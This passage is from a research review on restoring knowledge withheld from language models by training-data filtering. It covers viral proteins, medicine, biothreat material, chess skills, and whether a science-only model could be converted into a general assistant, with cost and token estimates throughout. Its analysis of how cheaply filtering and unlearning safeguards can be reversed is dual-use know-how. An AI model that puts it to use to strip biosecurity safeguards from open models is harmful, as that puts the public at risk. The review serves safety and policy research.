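The two smallest models had recovered by the first test, at a cost of at most about 13 cents. Bringing the largest to parity cost no more than about 80 dollars. The cost also depended on the measure, since restoring the ability to predict mutation effects cost a fraction of what it took to restore the ability to fill in hidden letters.

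To test whether the restored models had caught up only superficially, Maiwald and colleagues trained a restored model and its unfiltered twin further on a new task, scored by how well predictions correlate with laboratory results. On viral proteins, the two models' scores were within 0.001 of each other. Restoring the subject made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth as large as the gap on viral proteins that restoration closed. The study's main weakness is that the researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

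Two earlier studies tested the data filter in Evo 2, an open model of DNA. Its developers had left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version to see how much of the missing ability would return. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so blind guessing gives a perplexity of 4. On the genomes used for fine-tuning, the typical value fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On genomes the model had not seen, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, which was not significantly better than a control model trained on harmless sequences. Much of the apparent recovery was therefore specific to the genomes used for fine-tuning.

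Some ability carried over to a virus absent from all the training data of the fine-tuned Evo 2. The model scored 0.59 on a task about this virus, where 0.5 is chance and a specialised tool scored 0.8. The study had no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare with, so it is unknown what fraction of the lost ability this score represents. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) used the same model as its main test case and found that some excluded knowledge returned quickly with fine-tuning. It also found signs that some of the relevant information may have been in the filtered model before fine-tuning.

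### Adding a subject late

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present some evidence that a model can learn a subject after pretraining without being at a permanent disadvantage. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general material, plus specialist subjects of about 40 million tokens each, including the programming language Lisp. Some models had a specialist subject mixed in from the beginning, while others met it only in later fine-tuning. The two groups ended up about equally good at the subject, and the models that learned it late kept their general ability.

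This suggests that the order of training matters little, which is encouraging for anyone planning a conversion. But the material added late was only about 0.25% of the general data for each subject. Roland and colleagues warn that the methods may give different results when the added share is larger or the model trains on it several times, and a conversion would probably involve both.

### Whether larger models cost more to restore

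All these figures come from small models. How much training a large model would need depends on how the requirement grows with size, and the studies seem to contradict each other on this. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they need a larger share, and note the disagreement. Roland and colleagues gave every filtered model the same small amount of text, about half a million tokens per subject, and found that the larger ones, up to 5 billion parameters, recovered less of what they lacked.

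Much of the conflict comes from the way the share is defined:

share = tokens needed for parity ÷ tokens used in pretraining

Rathi and Radford followed the usual practice of training larger models on more data, so their largest model would have had about 30 times as many pretraining tokens as their smallest. Even if the number of tokens needed for parity had grown twentyfold over that range, it would have fallen as a share of the pretraining data. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the share rises whenever the number needed rises. Roland and colleagues also trained larger models on more data, so their fixed half-million tokens were a smaller share of the data for larger models. They give this as one reason why the larger models recovered less. All three results are compatible with a requirement that grows with model size, but more slowly than the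 pretraining data.

Restoring the subject can cost more in a larger model even if it takes a smaller share of the pretraining computation, because each token costs more to process. Over Rathi and Radford's range of model sizes, the computation for pretraining would have grown almost 900-fold. Unless the share also fell almost 900-fold, their larger models cost more to restore than their smaller ones.

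The rising share in proteins is also less certain than it sounds. Restoring the 3-billion-parameter model took three to six times as much computation as restoring the 650-million-parameter one. But the larger model needs 4.1 times as much computation per token, so the two may have needed the same number of tokens. On the main measure, the clear increase is between 150 and 650 million parameters, though predicting mutation effects did take more tokens in the largest model than in the next largest.

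Part of the disagreement may still be real. Larger protein models learned faster, but not by enough to make up for their wider gap to their unfiltered twins. Roland and colleagues suggest that the gap widens because a small model's progress on any subject is mostly progress in general language, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned general language, so more of its progress depends on text about the subject itself. Medical prose probably shares more with other prose than viral proteins share with other proteins, so for text, faster learning could outweigh the wider gap. Marosi and Antal have a more general explanation for declines in the training needed to restore a subject, which the next section examines.

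The two trends lead to very different forecasts. A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters and 315 billion pretraining tokens would cost about $440,000 to pretrain. Restoring a subject would cost less than $900 if it took 0.2% of pretraining, but as much as $43,000 if the cost grew with the square of the parameter count, which is slightly faster than it rose for proteins between 150 and 650 million parameters. Neither figure is very reliable, because the model is more than 20 times larger than any in those two studies. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. That may be true for a person working alone, but a company that could afford to pretrain the model could also afford either sum.

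### Costs that the experiments leave out

The published figures leave out failed attempts. For example, Rathi and Radford tried several learning rates (how much each training step changes the weights) for every model and reported the one that reached parity fastest. The extra runs add little expense for small models, but they could multiply the cost for a large one.

The cost of data varies much more. Medical papers are free to download, and Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding protein sequences because most of them are public. But O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than 200,000 dollars for building the datasets and tests that their field uses for hazardous knowledge. They estimate that suitable fine-tuning data alone could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Computation would cost about 50 dollars, so data would be nearly the whole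 expense. The difficulty of getting data would mostly disappear in a conversion to a general assistant, because ordinary writing is public and plentiful.

The cost of skilled labour is harder to estimate, and it is probably falling. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the research organisation GovAI, lists help with removing safeguards from open biological models as one way in which language models change the risk. It describes data filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them. A restricted scientific model trained on a great deal of program code might also be able to write and debug the software for its own conversion.

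Someone converting a model also has no version trained on unfiltered data to compare it with. To decide when to stop, they would have to write tests for each ability they wanted or rely on users' complaints. A developer can deliberately make the subject harder to restore, for instance with the suppression training in *DETER*, which a later section describes.

### One missing subject and all writing about people

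The filters in these experiments removed a small part of the data, from about 1% for all of Roland and colleagues' specialist subjects together to 18% of pages for medicine. A restricted scientific model would instead be trained on a small technical part of the data, with most ordinary writing removed.

The data left after filtering matters because a model learns a new subject partly from what it has already learned about related ones. Rathi and Radford defined medicine narrowly, so their filter was not meant to remove text about psychology, mental illness, public health, pregnancy or childcare. The remaining data would have included a lot about people who are ill, worried or looking after someone. The model had to learn about drugs, symptoms and procedures during fine-tuning, but not why people want to get better, whereas a model trained only on physics and code would have to learn both.

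Knowledge of people is also spread more thinly through text than medical knowledge is. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge found in a small number of documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can display without knowing particular facts. The rules on rental deposits are precise knowledge, but how people take offence is closer to a general tendency, and traces of it would survive almost any filter. Such leaks can matter a great deal. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data, so the filter missed much of its target text, the filtered models were as good at the withheld subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through its training.

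Adding up single subjects gives a very rough estimate of the training needed to restore all everyday knowledge. If that knowledge consisted of a hundred subjects the size of medicine, at less than 0.2% of pretraining each, restoring all of them would take less than a fifth of the original training. This estimate could be far too high, since the subjects overlap and learning one makes the next easier. It could also be too low, because every measurement comes from a model that already knew the other subjects.

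## Why missing skills become cheaper to add as a model improves

Some of what a model learns from the rest of its training data helps it learn a subject it lacks. Researchers call this transfer, and it reduces the data a model needs for a new skill. It may explain why Rathi and Radford's larger models recovered medicine with a smaller share of their pretraining. Whether a better scientific model would also need less fine-tuning to become a general assistant depends on how much its scientific training helps with the skills an assistant needs.

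### Transfer measured as data

In 2021 a team at OpenAI found a way to express transfer as an amount of data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained some models only on Python, a programming language, and others on English text first and Python afterwards. They then worked out how much more Python the first kind of model would have needed to predict Python as well as the second. They called this the effective data transferred, and a simple formula fitted it well:

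D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both in characters. N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and positions in the text. For transfer from English to Python, the values estimated from the experiments are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 100 million parameters fine-tuned on a million characters of Python, the formula gives pretraining on English a value equivalent to about 250 million characters of Python, or 250 times the fine-tuning data. A model ten times larger would gain the equivalent of 600 million characters. Ten times as much Python would raise the gain to only 380 million, or 38 times the fine-tuning data, so transfer matters most when the model is large and the new data are scarce. If half of the pretraining data is code in other programming languages,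 the gain for the original model and Python data rises from 250 million to about 870 million characters.

The formula applies only when there is much less new data than the model could use. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models pretrained on English ended up worse than models trained on Python from the start, and more Python did not fix this. Hernandez and colleagues called this effect ossification, though they did not try hard to remove it by tuning and thought large models might behave differently. They also measured transfer only from general text to code. Converting a scientific model requires transfer in the opposite direction, from specialized data to general text, and they did not assume that transfer is equally strong both ways.

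Later work has mostly confirmed that pretraining saves data, but not always that pretraining closer to the new task saves more. *Measuring Cross-lingual Transfer in Bytes* (2024) applied the same measure to human languages. After fine-tuning on 6 million tokens of a new language, most models had gained the equivalent of 50 to 100 megabytes of text in it, and the language they started from made little difference. For models of heart recordings, *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) found that pretraining saved data on all six tasks tested, with the largest saving on the task closest to the pretraining. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found one pretraining set that helped models of every size, and larger ones more.

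### Withholding one skill

These studies compare whole datasets. Marosi and Antal instead withheld individual skills, which let them measure how much of a skill a model learns from the rest of its data.

Marosi and Antal's method works like the milder form of Rathi and Radford's token filter. In the chess experiments, each token is a move, and the player to move is in check in about 7% of positions. The model still read the replies to check, but Marosi and Antal could keep any fraction of the weight adjustments that train it to predict them, from none to all. They measured the model's skill at escaping check by comparing the probability it gave to legal escapes with the probability it gave to moves that leave the king under attack.

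A model might reply badly to check just because it is bad at chess. To rule this out, they compared models at the same background loss, meaning the same prediction error on everything except the withheld moves. The effect of withholding part of the training signal then follows from the odds, which are the probability of a legal escape divided by the probability of an unsafe move:

odds with a fraction f kept = f × (odds with everything kept) + (1 − f) × (odds with nothing kept)

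Suppose a normally trained model has odds of 8 (a probability of 89%), and a model that keeps none of the signal has odds of 1 (50%). A model that keeps a tenth of the signal should then have odds of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 (63%).

As all three models get better at chess in general, the normal model's lead grows. Over most of the range in the experiments, its odds grew about fivefold, while the odds of the model with nothing kept grew by only half. In the example, those odds become 40 and 1.5, and the model with a tenth kept reaches 5.35, a probability of 84%. That is a large improvement, but the normal model's odds are now 7.5 times as high, up from 4.7 times. This would explain why filtering does more damage in larger models, which usually progress further.

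In chess, the equation predicted the measured results closely without adjustment. It also predicted recall of capital cities in 7-billion-parameter models, with a typical error less than half the difference between two training runs. For most other skills, the equation needed extra fitted numbers. Withholding whole documents had a similar effect to withholding the training signal. Removing games that contain a check produced 78–87% as much delay.

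### What it costs to add the skill later

Marosi and Antal then took models that had never received the signal, turned it on, and counted how many tokens it took for 60% of the model's probability to be on legal moves. Starting from the most advanced version of each model, this took at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a new model of the same size needed.

That range leaves out 50 steps spent restarting the optimizer, the program that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights. The optimizer keeps running averages of past errors, which the saved weights do not include. Counting those steps raises the range to 3.1–7.5%. The restart steps did not use the withheld signal, so the lower range is the better guide to how much special data a skill needs, while the higher range is the better guide to the total computation.

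The cost depended mostly on how good a normally trained model would be at the same background loss. Marosi and Antal measure this in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds. If the normal model is above the target level, they call the difference a surplus. Across chess, web text and molecules written as strings, one line roughly describes the cost:

cost as a share of training from scratch ≈ 0.3 × 10^(−0.97 × surplus)

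If the target score is 60% and a normal model at the same stage would score 70%, the surplus is 0.44 logits and adding the skill takes about 11% as much training as starting from scratch. If the normal model would score 90%, the surplus is 1.8 logits and the figure is about 0.5%. When each domain was fitted separately, the training needed fell about tenfold per logit of surplus in chess and web text but only fourfold in molecules. Individual results typically differed from the common trend line by a factor of about two.

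General progress therefore makes a missing skill easier to add, even while the model's score on that skill barely moves. This fits Rathi and Radford's falling share. It also means that a restricted model's test scores are a poor guide to how easily someone could convert it. Among models that scored near the bottom on a withheld skill, the score correctly predicted which of two models would be easier to teach 53% of the time, barely better than chance, while the surplus did so 85% of the time.

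To test whether a trained network simply learns anything quickly, Marosi and Antal made up a false rule by swapping each correct reply for another move according to a fixed scheme. Untrained models found the false rule about as easy to learn as the true one, but models that already played chess needed 2.4–16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule. In one small model, learning the true rule took 0.8% as much training as starting from scratch, and learning the false one took about 10%. Most of the reduction came from knowing chess, though even the false rule was easier to learn for a network that could already follow the game.

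The new training changed little besides moving probability away from moves that ignored the check. The model still ranked the legal replies in the same order, because it had already learned to judge them from other positions. In models of 64 million parameters, Marosi and Antal saved the weight change, which was 1.5% of the size of the weights, and added it to later versions of the same model, which gained the skill with no further training. The change did nothing for a model that had started from different random weights. If this worked for a full conversion, a developer could convert a scientific model once and add the same weight change to later versions, but nobody has tried it on that scale.

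### Capitals and Rust at 7 billion parameters

The same pattern appeared in much larger models. Marosi and Antal withheld countries' capitals from two 7-billion-parameter models. The final versions then learned them with 1.1% and 1.8% of the tokens needed from scratch, for about three or four dollars of computation. Somewhat earlier versions needed 11–22%, and the earliest ones did not reach the target in the time allowed.

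The Rust model from the same study had received 3% of the usual share of Rust documents. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model, and closed half of that gap soon after training continued on the ordinary mixture of text. The recovery looks more expensive in its later stages, or with the Rust text that got through the filter included:

| Part of the accuracy gap closed | Half | Three quarters | Nine tenths |
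|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens after the filter was lifted | 9.4 million | 40 million | 341 million |
| Share of the tokens the unfiltered model needed for the same accuracy | 2.1% | 3.4% | 13% |
| The same share, counting Rust text the filter had missed | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| Share of the filtered model's training up to then | 0.24% | 1.0% | 8.7% |

The third row is much higher because the filter had let through about 259,000 tokens of Rust, as much as 117 million tokens of the ordinary mixture would contain. The second row doesn't include this earlier training. But only about 0.2% of the mixture is Rust, so half the gap closed after roughly 21,000 new Rust tokens. Someone with a collection of Rust programs could probably have closed half the gap with far less training in total.

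The filtered model's ability to write programs recovered much later than its ability to predict terms. When the filter was lifted, 18% of its Rust functions compiled, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. After another 126 million tokens, it had closed more than three quarters of the gap in predicting terms, but still only 20% of its functions compiled. That figure reached 37% after 500 million tokens, which equaled about 13% of its earlier training and cost $70 in computation. The two models were then nearly equal, partly because the unfiltered one had fallen to 41% after training on the same extra text. A converted model might likewise predict everyday writing well long before it was useful as an assistant.

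These results make it harder to explain why O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning about biological threats. Their fine-tuning was tiny compared with pretraining, but it included about 300 million tokens on the missing subject, while the whole Rust recovery used only about 1.1 million. Their unfiltered model had trained on far more text, so the filtered models had more to catch up on, and the exam questions may have been a harder test than predicting terms.

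### Never learned, or learned and removed

A developer could also train a model on everything and remove its knowledge of people afterwards, but this would probably be much easier to reverse. Marosi and Antal removed the ability to respond to check from trained chess models in several ways, such as training them to get the replies wrong or disrupting their internal signals in positions where they were in check. Starting from the same score, models that had never learned the skill needed 5–20 times as many tokens to reach the target as models that had learned and lost it. Models trained to get the replies wrong recovered most of the skill within 12 steps of chess training that included no replies to check, while models that had never learned it barely changed.

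This is likely because removal stops a model from using a skill but leaves in the weights much of what the skill relied on. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar difference for biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Undoing RMU, the scrambling method that Rathi and Radford also used for comparison, took 13 million tokens of biology text. Undoing a filter that dropped only biology articles took 85 million, and undoing a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science took 92 million.

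Their own method also took 92 million, even though the model is trained on biology. During training, the method steers what the model learns about biology into a small set of weights, which the developer then sets to zero. So a model can learn a subject, lose it and still be slow to relearn it, provided that little of it remains in the other weights.

Never having learned a skill doesn't always give an advantage over having it removed. Marosi and Antal's removal methods did not fully work for grammatical agreement in web text, and models that had never learned it needed only 0.8–2.7 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had undergone removal. *UNO* (2025) tested small image generators and found that removed handwritten digits came back more slowly than a model that had never seen them learned them, while a removed feature of faces came back faster.

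### Small amounts of leftover data

According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built catches 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it removes at that setting is harmless. Even the 2% it misses could matter. Small chess models that had kept 3% of the training signal for replies to check later needed only a quarter as much training as models that had kept none.

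The equation for the odds suggests why. Late in training, the model had learned about as much about replies to check from the rest of the chess data as it would have from 1.5% of the withheld signal. Leaving another 3% of that signal in the training data roughly triples this amount. The last few percent of a filter's target therefore affect what the model learns much more than their share of the data would suggest, and they are usually the hardest to remove.

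Hernandez and colleagues found a similar effect while checking whether stray Python in their English text had caused the transfer they measured. Before any fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python as if they had trained on Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If stray code fully explained this, deliberately adding that much Python should have doubled the effective amount. It rose 4.5-fold, so a little real Python helped a model more when it had also learned from English.

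Some information about excluded subjects may remain in the training data but be too rare to matter. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes thresholds, which depend on the model's size, for how common a fact must be before a model learns it. A larger model might therefore get a useful start from the little that technical writing reveals about people, even if a small model learns nothing from it.

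### Whether better science helps with people

If general progress makes missing skills easier to add, a scientific model should become easier to convert into a general assistant as it gets better at science. The chess results support this only when the old and new skills have a lot in common. A model not trained on check still had some knowledge of it, much of which came from closely related positions where a careless move would expose the king. Withholding those positions from training as well removed 63% of this indirect knowledge. Withholding random groups of positions removed 33% or 19%, roughly in line with the number withheld.

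Transfer can also fail between skills that look almost identical. Marosi and Antal took a model trained on chess games without check and trained it on about 3,000 replies to checks by a knight, which a player cannot block with another piece. Its probability of making a legal move after such checks rose from 57% to 90%, but in positions where blocking was the only legal reply, it fell from 39% to 35%. If transfer fails between such similar skills, there is little reason to expect it between skills as different as quantum chemistry and breaking bad news.

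Evidence from ordinary datasets also suggests limits. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) compared 52 open models to estimate which kinds of training data help one another. Combining code with mathematics or science helped more than the sum of their separate effects, but mathematics and books seemed to interfere with each other. These are correlations across models that differ in many ways, and the training runs that tested the approach used models with at most 150 million parameters.

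For models of proofs or other formal material, the closest experiments train a model on abstract patterns before ordinary text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reported that about 2 million tokens of such data could cut the ordinary text needed to reach the same loss by about 45%. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) tested other abstract data, including nested brackets. Extra training on it helped when the model then saw 50 or 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion. Part of an earlier reported gain came from a poor choice of starting weights in the ordinary model. A conversion would probably use well over a billion tokens, so these results suggest that abstract training would do little to reduce the ordinary text needed. But the abstract training in these experiments was brief, and a model pretrained entirely on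 proofs might have learned more that carries over.

The cost formula can't answer the question either, because it requires knowing how well a normal model would do at the missing skill if it had the same error on everything else. In chess, everything else was the other 93% of positions. A restricted scientific model is missing most of everyday life, and its error on physics papers is very weak evidence of how well a normal model would handle a quarrel between neighbours. Getting better at science should make it easier to teach such a model to follow exact instructions, use software tools or keep track of a long document, since technical work already involves all of these. It might make almost no difference to teaching the model about families, rent or hurt feelings.

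## When most ordinary writing was left out

The models that relearned a subject or skill in the experiments above had only that one gap, but a restricted scientific model would have gaps in almost every area outside its technical subjects. The closest evidence on gaps that wide comes from models trained on one kind of text and then on a very different kind, such as old books then modern software, code then prose, or English then Hebrew.

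### From old books to software repair

The 1930 model talkie had the widest gap of these, because its training text is older than the digital computer. Levine and colleagues first tested whether it could pick up Python from a few example programs in its prompt, without further training. They gave talkie, and smaller models trained on the same kind of text, 100 attempts at each problem in a standard test of short Python functions. The models solved far fewer problems than their counterparts trained on web text, which includes code, although the number rose slowly with more pretraining. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. For instance, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

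Ricardo Olmedo, a machine learning researcher who publishes models as ricdomolm, fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 records of an AI agent repairing software. He then tested it on 446 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports where a repair counts only if the project's own tests pass. It solved 4.48% of them, or 20 tasks in an average run, according to ricdomolm's *talkie-1930-coder*. The twin pretrained on web text had the same design and the same amount of pretraining computation. After fine-tuning on the same records, it solved 5.75%, or about 26 tasks, according to ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*. Both sources are short model cards, and there seems to be no paper with more detail.

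If the records were as long as those in Olmedo's earlier work, about 14,000 tokens each, the fine-tuning used about 1.4 billion tokens. That would cost about $360 at the usual rate, plus extra because the texts are long. This is roughly 0.5% of talkie's pretraining cost.

The small difference between the two models may not be real. The 1930 model solved 23, 18, 20, 23 and 16 tasks in its five runs, and the web model solved 31, 23 and 23 in its three. Leaving out the run that solved 31 removes about half of the gap. The difference is 1.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.7, so the results are compatible with no gap or with one twice as large. Every run tested the same trained copy of each model, so the runs don't measure how much the scores would change if Olmedo repeated the fine-tuning.

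A bigger problem is that both scores are very low. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) had trained a modern 1.7-billion-parameter model on 400,000 similar records, and it solved 18.6% of SWE-bench Verified. A modern 4-billion-parameter chat model solved 4.0% with no such training, about the same share as the two talkie models solved with it. These comparisons are loose, since the modern models had seen far more text and the newer experiment used a quarter as many records. But the web twin did badly too, so talkie's weakness can't be mainly due to its old books. Both models are weak by current standards. When Luo and colleagues gave untuned models easy school science questions, talkie got 55.8% right, GPT-2 XL (from 2019) got 50.8%, and a recent 4-billion-parameter model got 77.4%. If two models fail nearly every repair task, even a large difference in their programming ability might change the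 score by only a few tasks, so a stronger pair could be much further apart.

Olmedo's experiment is also the reverse of converting a scientific model. Before fine-tuning, talkie already had the English needed for a bug report, and its training text included a great deal about people who want something fixed. It lacked a technical skill with strict rules, and the records demonstrated exactly the kind of task in the test. A scientific model being turned into an assistant lacks knowledge of thousands of unrelated topics. The experiment is decent evidence that a model can start on a wholly unfamiliar field for a few hundred dollars, but poor evidence that a model of physics could learn about family life for the same price.

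### Learning language from technical prose alone

For a model trained on technical prose, it matters how much general language it can learn from that prose. Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, collected 18.5 billion tokens of what programmers write around their code: bug reports, questions and answers from the forum Stack Overflow, and summaries of research papers. They replaced blocks of code with a placeholder and used no encyclopedias or general web pages. They then trained 12 existing model designs from random weights, each on 3.3 billion tokens of this prose.

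The researchers measured general language ability with seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of tests that most college-educated English speakers can do without special knowledge. The tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, choosing the more likely cause of an event and working out who a pronoun refers to. The table gives five of the 12 designs and the average.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary version | Trained only on software prose |
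|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT base | 150 million | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 58.7% | 56.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.6 billion | 59.8% | 55.8% |
| BERT base | 108 million | 59.3% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 71.9% | 51.3% |
| Average of all 12 | | 62.3% | 52.5% |

The 10-point gap is larger than it looks because six of the seven tasks have only two possible answers, so a model can score around 50% by guessing. Above that baseline, the models trained on software prose gained only about a fifth as much as the ordinary ones. Peña and Herbold also fine-tuned every model on examples of each task before testing it, which helped the models trained on software prose somewhat.

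Much of the gap probably comes from the amount of training rather than the kind of text. Meta trained the ordinary Llama model on up to 9 trillion tokens, about 2,700 times as many as its twin received. The study based its training budget on the size of BERT's original dataset, 3.3 billion words, but even BERT went through that dataset about 40 times. The training settings may also have been wrong for some models. Peña and Herbold used one low learning rate throughout, and two of the larger models scored only about 21% on tests about software text, which they had trained on, while their ordinary versions scored 57% and 63%. Those two training runs appear to have failed, and they lower the average.

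One comparison avoids most of these problems. Peña and Herbold trained the four smallest models for longer, on 9 to 12 billion tokens of the same prose, roughly three times as much as before. The models' average score on the software tests rose from 69.7% to 71.6%, nearly level with the ordinary versions, while their average on general language went from 53.8% to 53.2%. If the same holds for larger models, a developer could keep improving a restricted model's science for a long time without teaching it much about everything else. But bug reports are full of requests, complaints and thanks, so a model trained on physics papers might start out even worse at general language.

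The study also includes a small conversion from a specialized model toward a general one. StarCoder2 3B, which was trained mostly on code with some text mixed in, scored 56.9% on SuperGLUE. After continued pretraining on 348 million tokens of software prose, it scored 64.0%, closing nearly half of the gap to the ordinary Llama model of the same size. The computation cost about $21. Continuing to 3.3 billion tokens brought no further improvement. The larger StarCoder2 model gained less than two points, which is too small a change to be sure of. Peña and Herbold think code models have the most to gain because their pretraining gave natural language so little weight. But StarCoder2 had already seen some ordinary language, so the extra training may mostly have brought out what it already knew. Software prose is also unlikely to have taught it about subjects such as tenancy or grief.

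### From code to common sense at Microsoft

Microsoft's phi models of 2023 may appear to show a full conversion from code to everyday knowledge. Gunasekar and colleagues built phi-1, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to write Python. They trained it on about 7 billion tokens of selected code and of programming textbooks written by GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's main chat model. Three months later, Li and colleagues released phi-1.5, which had the same design and size but could also answer questions about everyday situations. It did about as well on common-sense tests as models five times larger.

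However, phi-1.5 was trained from random weights, not fine-tuned from phi-1. Its developers reused the phi-1 data and added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks on general knowledge and common sense, generated from 20,000 chosen topics. They trained the model on 150 billion tokens by repeating the combined data several times, with four fifths of the tokens coming from the new material. At the usual rate, this training costs about $3,900.

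The comparison therefore doesn't show how much phi-1's existing weights would have saved. It does suggest that a small model needs roughly tens of billions of tokens of dense, well-chosen text to acquire passable common sense. That is far more than the single-subject experiments needed, but training a model of this size on that much text is still cheap. That cost excludes generating the textbooks, which depended on a much larger model that already had knowledge of ordinary life.

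Adding common-sense training did not obviously make phi-1.5 worse at programming. It solved 34% of the problems in the Python test that talkie also attempted. The finished phi-1 solved 51%, but only 29% before its extra training on programming exercises.

### Teaching an English model Hebrew

Developers often add a language to a finished model, using far more data than any of the experiments on restoring a single subject used. In *Dicta-LM 3.0*, Shmidman, Shmidman and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of three open models with 1.7, 12 and 24 billion parameters. They trained each on about 100 billion tokens of Hebrew and 30 billion of English, then on another 18 billion tokens of mostly long documents. At the usual rate, this costs about $5,000 for the smallest model and $71,000 for the largest. Alibaba had already pretrained the smallest model on about 36 trillion tokens, so the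 Hebrew project added only 0.4%.

All three models already knew some Hebrew. The largest averaged 66.0% on a set of Hebrew tests before the extra training and 72.5% after it. Scores improved on nearly every kind of task, but by very different amounts. The largest model's score on trivia about Israel rose from 58.5% to 82.7%, while its score on questions about a given passage fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.6%. It could already read Hebrew well enough to find answers in a passage, but it lacked local knowledge. The smallest model gained only 5.7 points on the trivia from the same training text, perhaps because a small model retains fewer facts.

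A science-only model would need to learn different things from ordinary text than a model being adapted to a new language. A model trained on general English already has the concept of a landlord, so learning Hebrew mostly means attaching a new word to it. A model trained on technical prose has plenty of English words but lacks many everyday concepts. The language projects are therefore a doubtful guide to how much training a science-only model would need. They could overestimate the amount, because much of their data teaches grammar and vocabulary that a model trained on English papers already has, or underestimate it, because their models had already learned about everyday life in pretraining.

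### A vocabulary built for the wrong text

Before training starts, developers set the list of tokens a model can read and write. The usual method starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pairs, so common words in the training data become single tokens and rare words are split into several. In a vocabulary built from physics papers, "eigenvalue" might be one token while "grandmother" takes four.

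Conversion takes more computation when a scientific vocabulary splits everyday text into more tokens. If everyday text needs 50% more tokens, each page takes 50% more computation to train on and to generate, and less of a conversation fits into the model's context window. Shmidman and colleagues report this problem in Hebrew, where many models split ordinary words badly, and they chose their starting models partly by how few tokens each needed for Hebrew text. Peña and Herbold built new vocabularies from software text for the models they trained from scratch, and they warn that this might explain part of the gap between those models and the ordinary versions.

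Anyone with the model's weights can extend its vocabulary. Each new token needs a row of numbers at the model's input and usually another at its output. For a hypothetical 7-billion-parameter model that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, adding 20,000 everyday words would mean about 164 million new parameters, or just over 2% of the total. These parameters have to be learned, but those for a new word can start from the average of the tokens that previously spelled it instead of from random numbers. A model of technical English would need few additions, since most common words also appear in papers, but a model of formal proofs would need a largely new vocabulary.

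### Losing the science while learning the rest

Training on new material can overwrite what a model knew before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The standard remedy is to mix in some of the old material. When Shmidman and colleagues trained models on Hebrew, they made a quarter of the data English for this reason, which added a third to the computation the Hebrew alone would have needed. They also mixed a tenth of pretraining data into the chat training. The largest model's average on three English tests fell from 76.1% to 74.8%, while the two smaller models' averages rose slightly.

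Peña and Herbold took no such precautions when they continued training existing models, and they found no general pattern of forgetting. Most models that predict the next token, as assistants do, kept or slightly improved their general language scores. One of the models that fill in hidden words, ModernBERT large, had a worrying drop. It scored 67.9% before the extra training, 69.0% after 2.9 billion tokens, and 62.3% after 3.3 billion. They ran the training only once, so this could be a fluke, but anyone doing a conversion would want to test often and keep earlier copies of the model.

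Neither study tested whether a model keeps difficult technical skills while it learns about ordinary life. Peña and Herbold did not check whether their code models could still program. The Hebrew models were tested on common sense and school science, which are much easier than research. To preserve technical skills, a developer can mix the original technical data into the fine-tuning data. Someone else with the weights could use public papers and code, which would probably work nearly as well. They could also keep an unmodified copy of the model for technical questions, and someone who only wants an assistant doesn't need the model to stay good at physics.

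### Stray passages and GPT-2's French

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the best-known example of a model learning from text that a filter missed. Its developers removed pages in other languages from their 40 gigabytes of web text, but they later found that about 10 megabytes of French remained, or one part in 4,000, and the model had learned some French from it. Much of this French was in English articles that quoted a French phrase and translated it.

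GPT-2 could nonetheless translate a little. Its French-to-English translations scored 11.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. The best system that had also learned without matched pairs of sentences scored 33.5, though such systems typically used about 500 times as much French. From English to French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than translating word by word with a dictionary. The gap makes sense because GPT-2 was fluent only in English, and the second task required it to write French rather than just understand it. A scientific model whose training data included a few stray passages about people might likewise be able to follow a story about a quarrel long before it could give useful advice on one.

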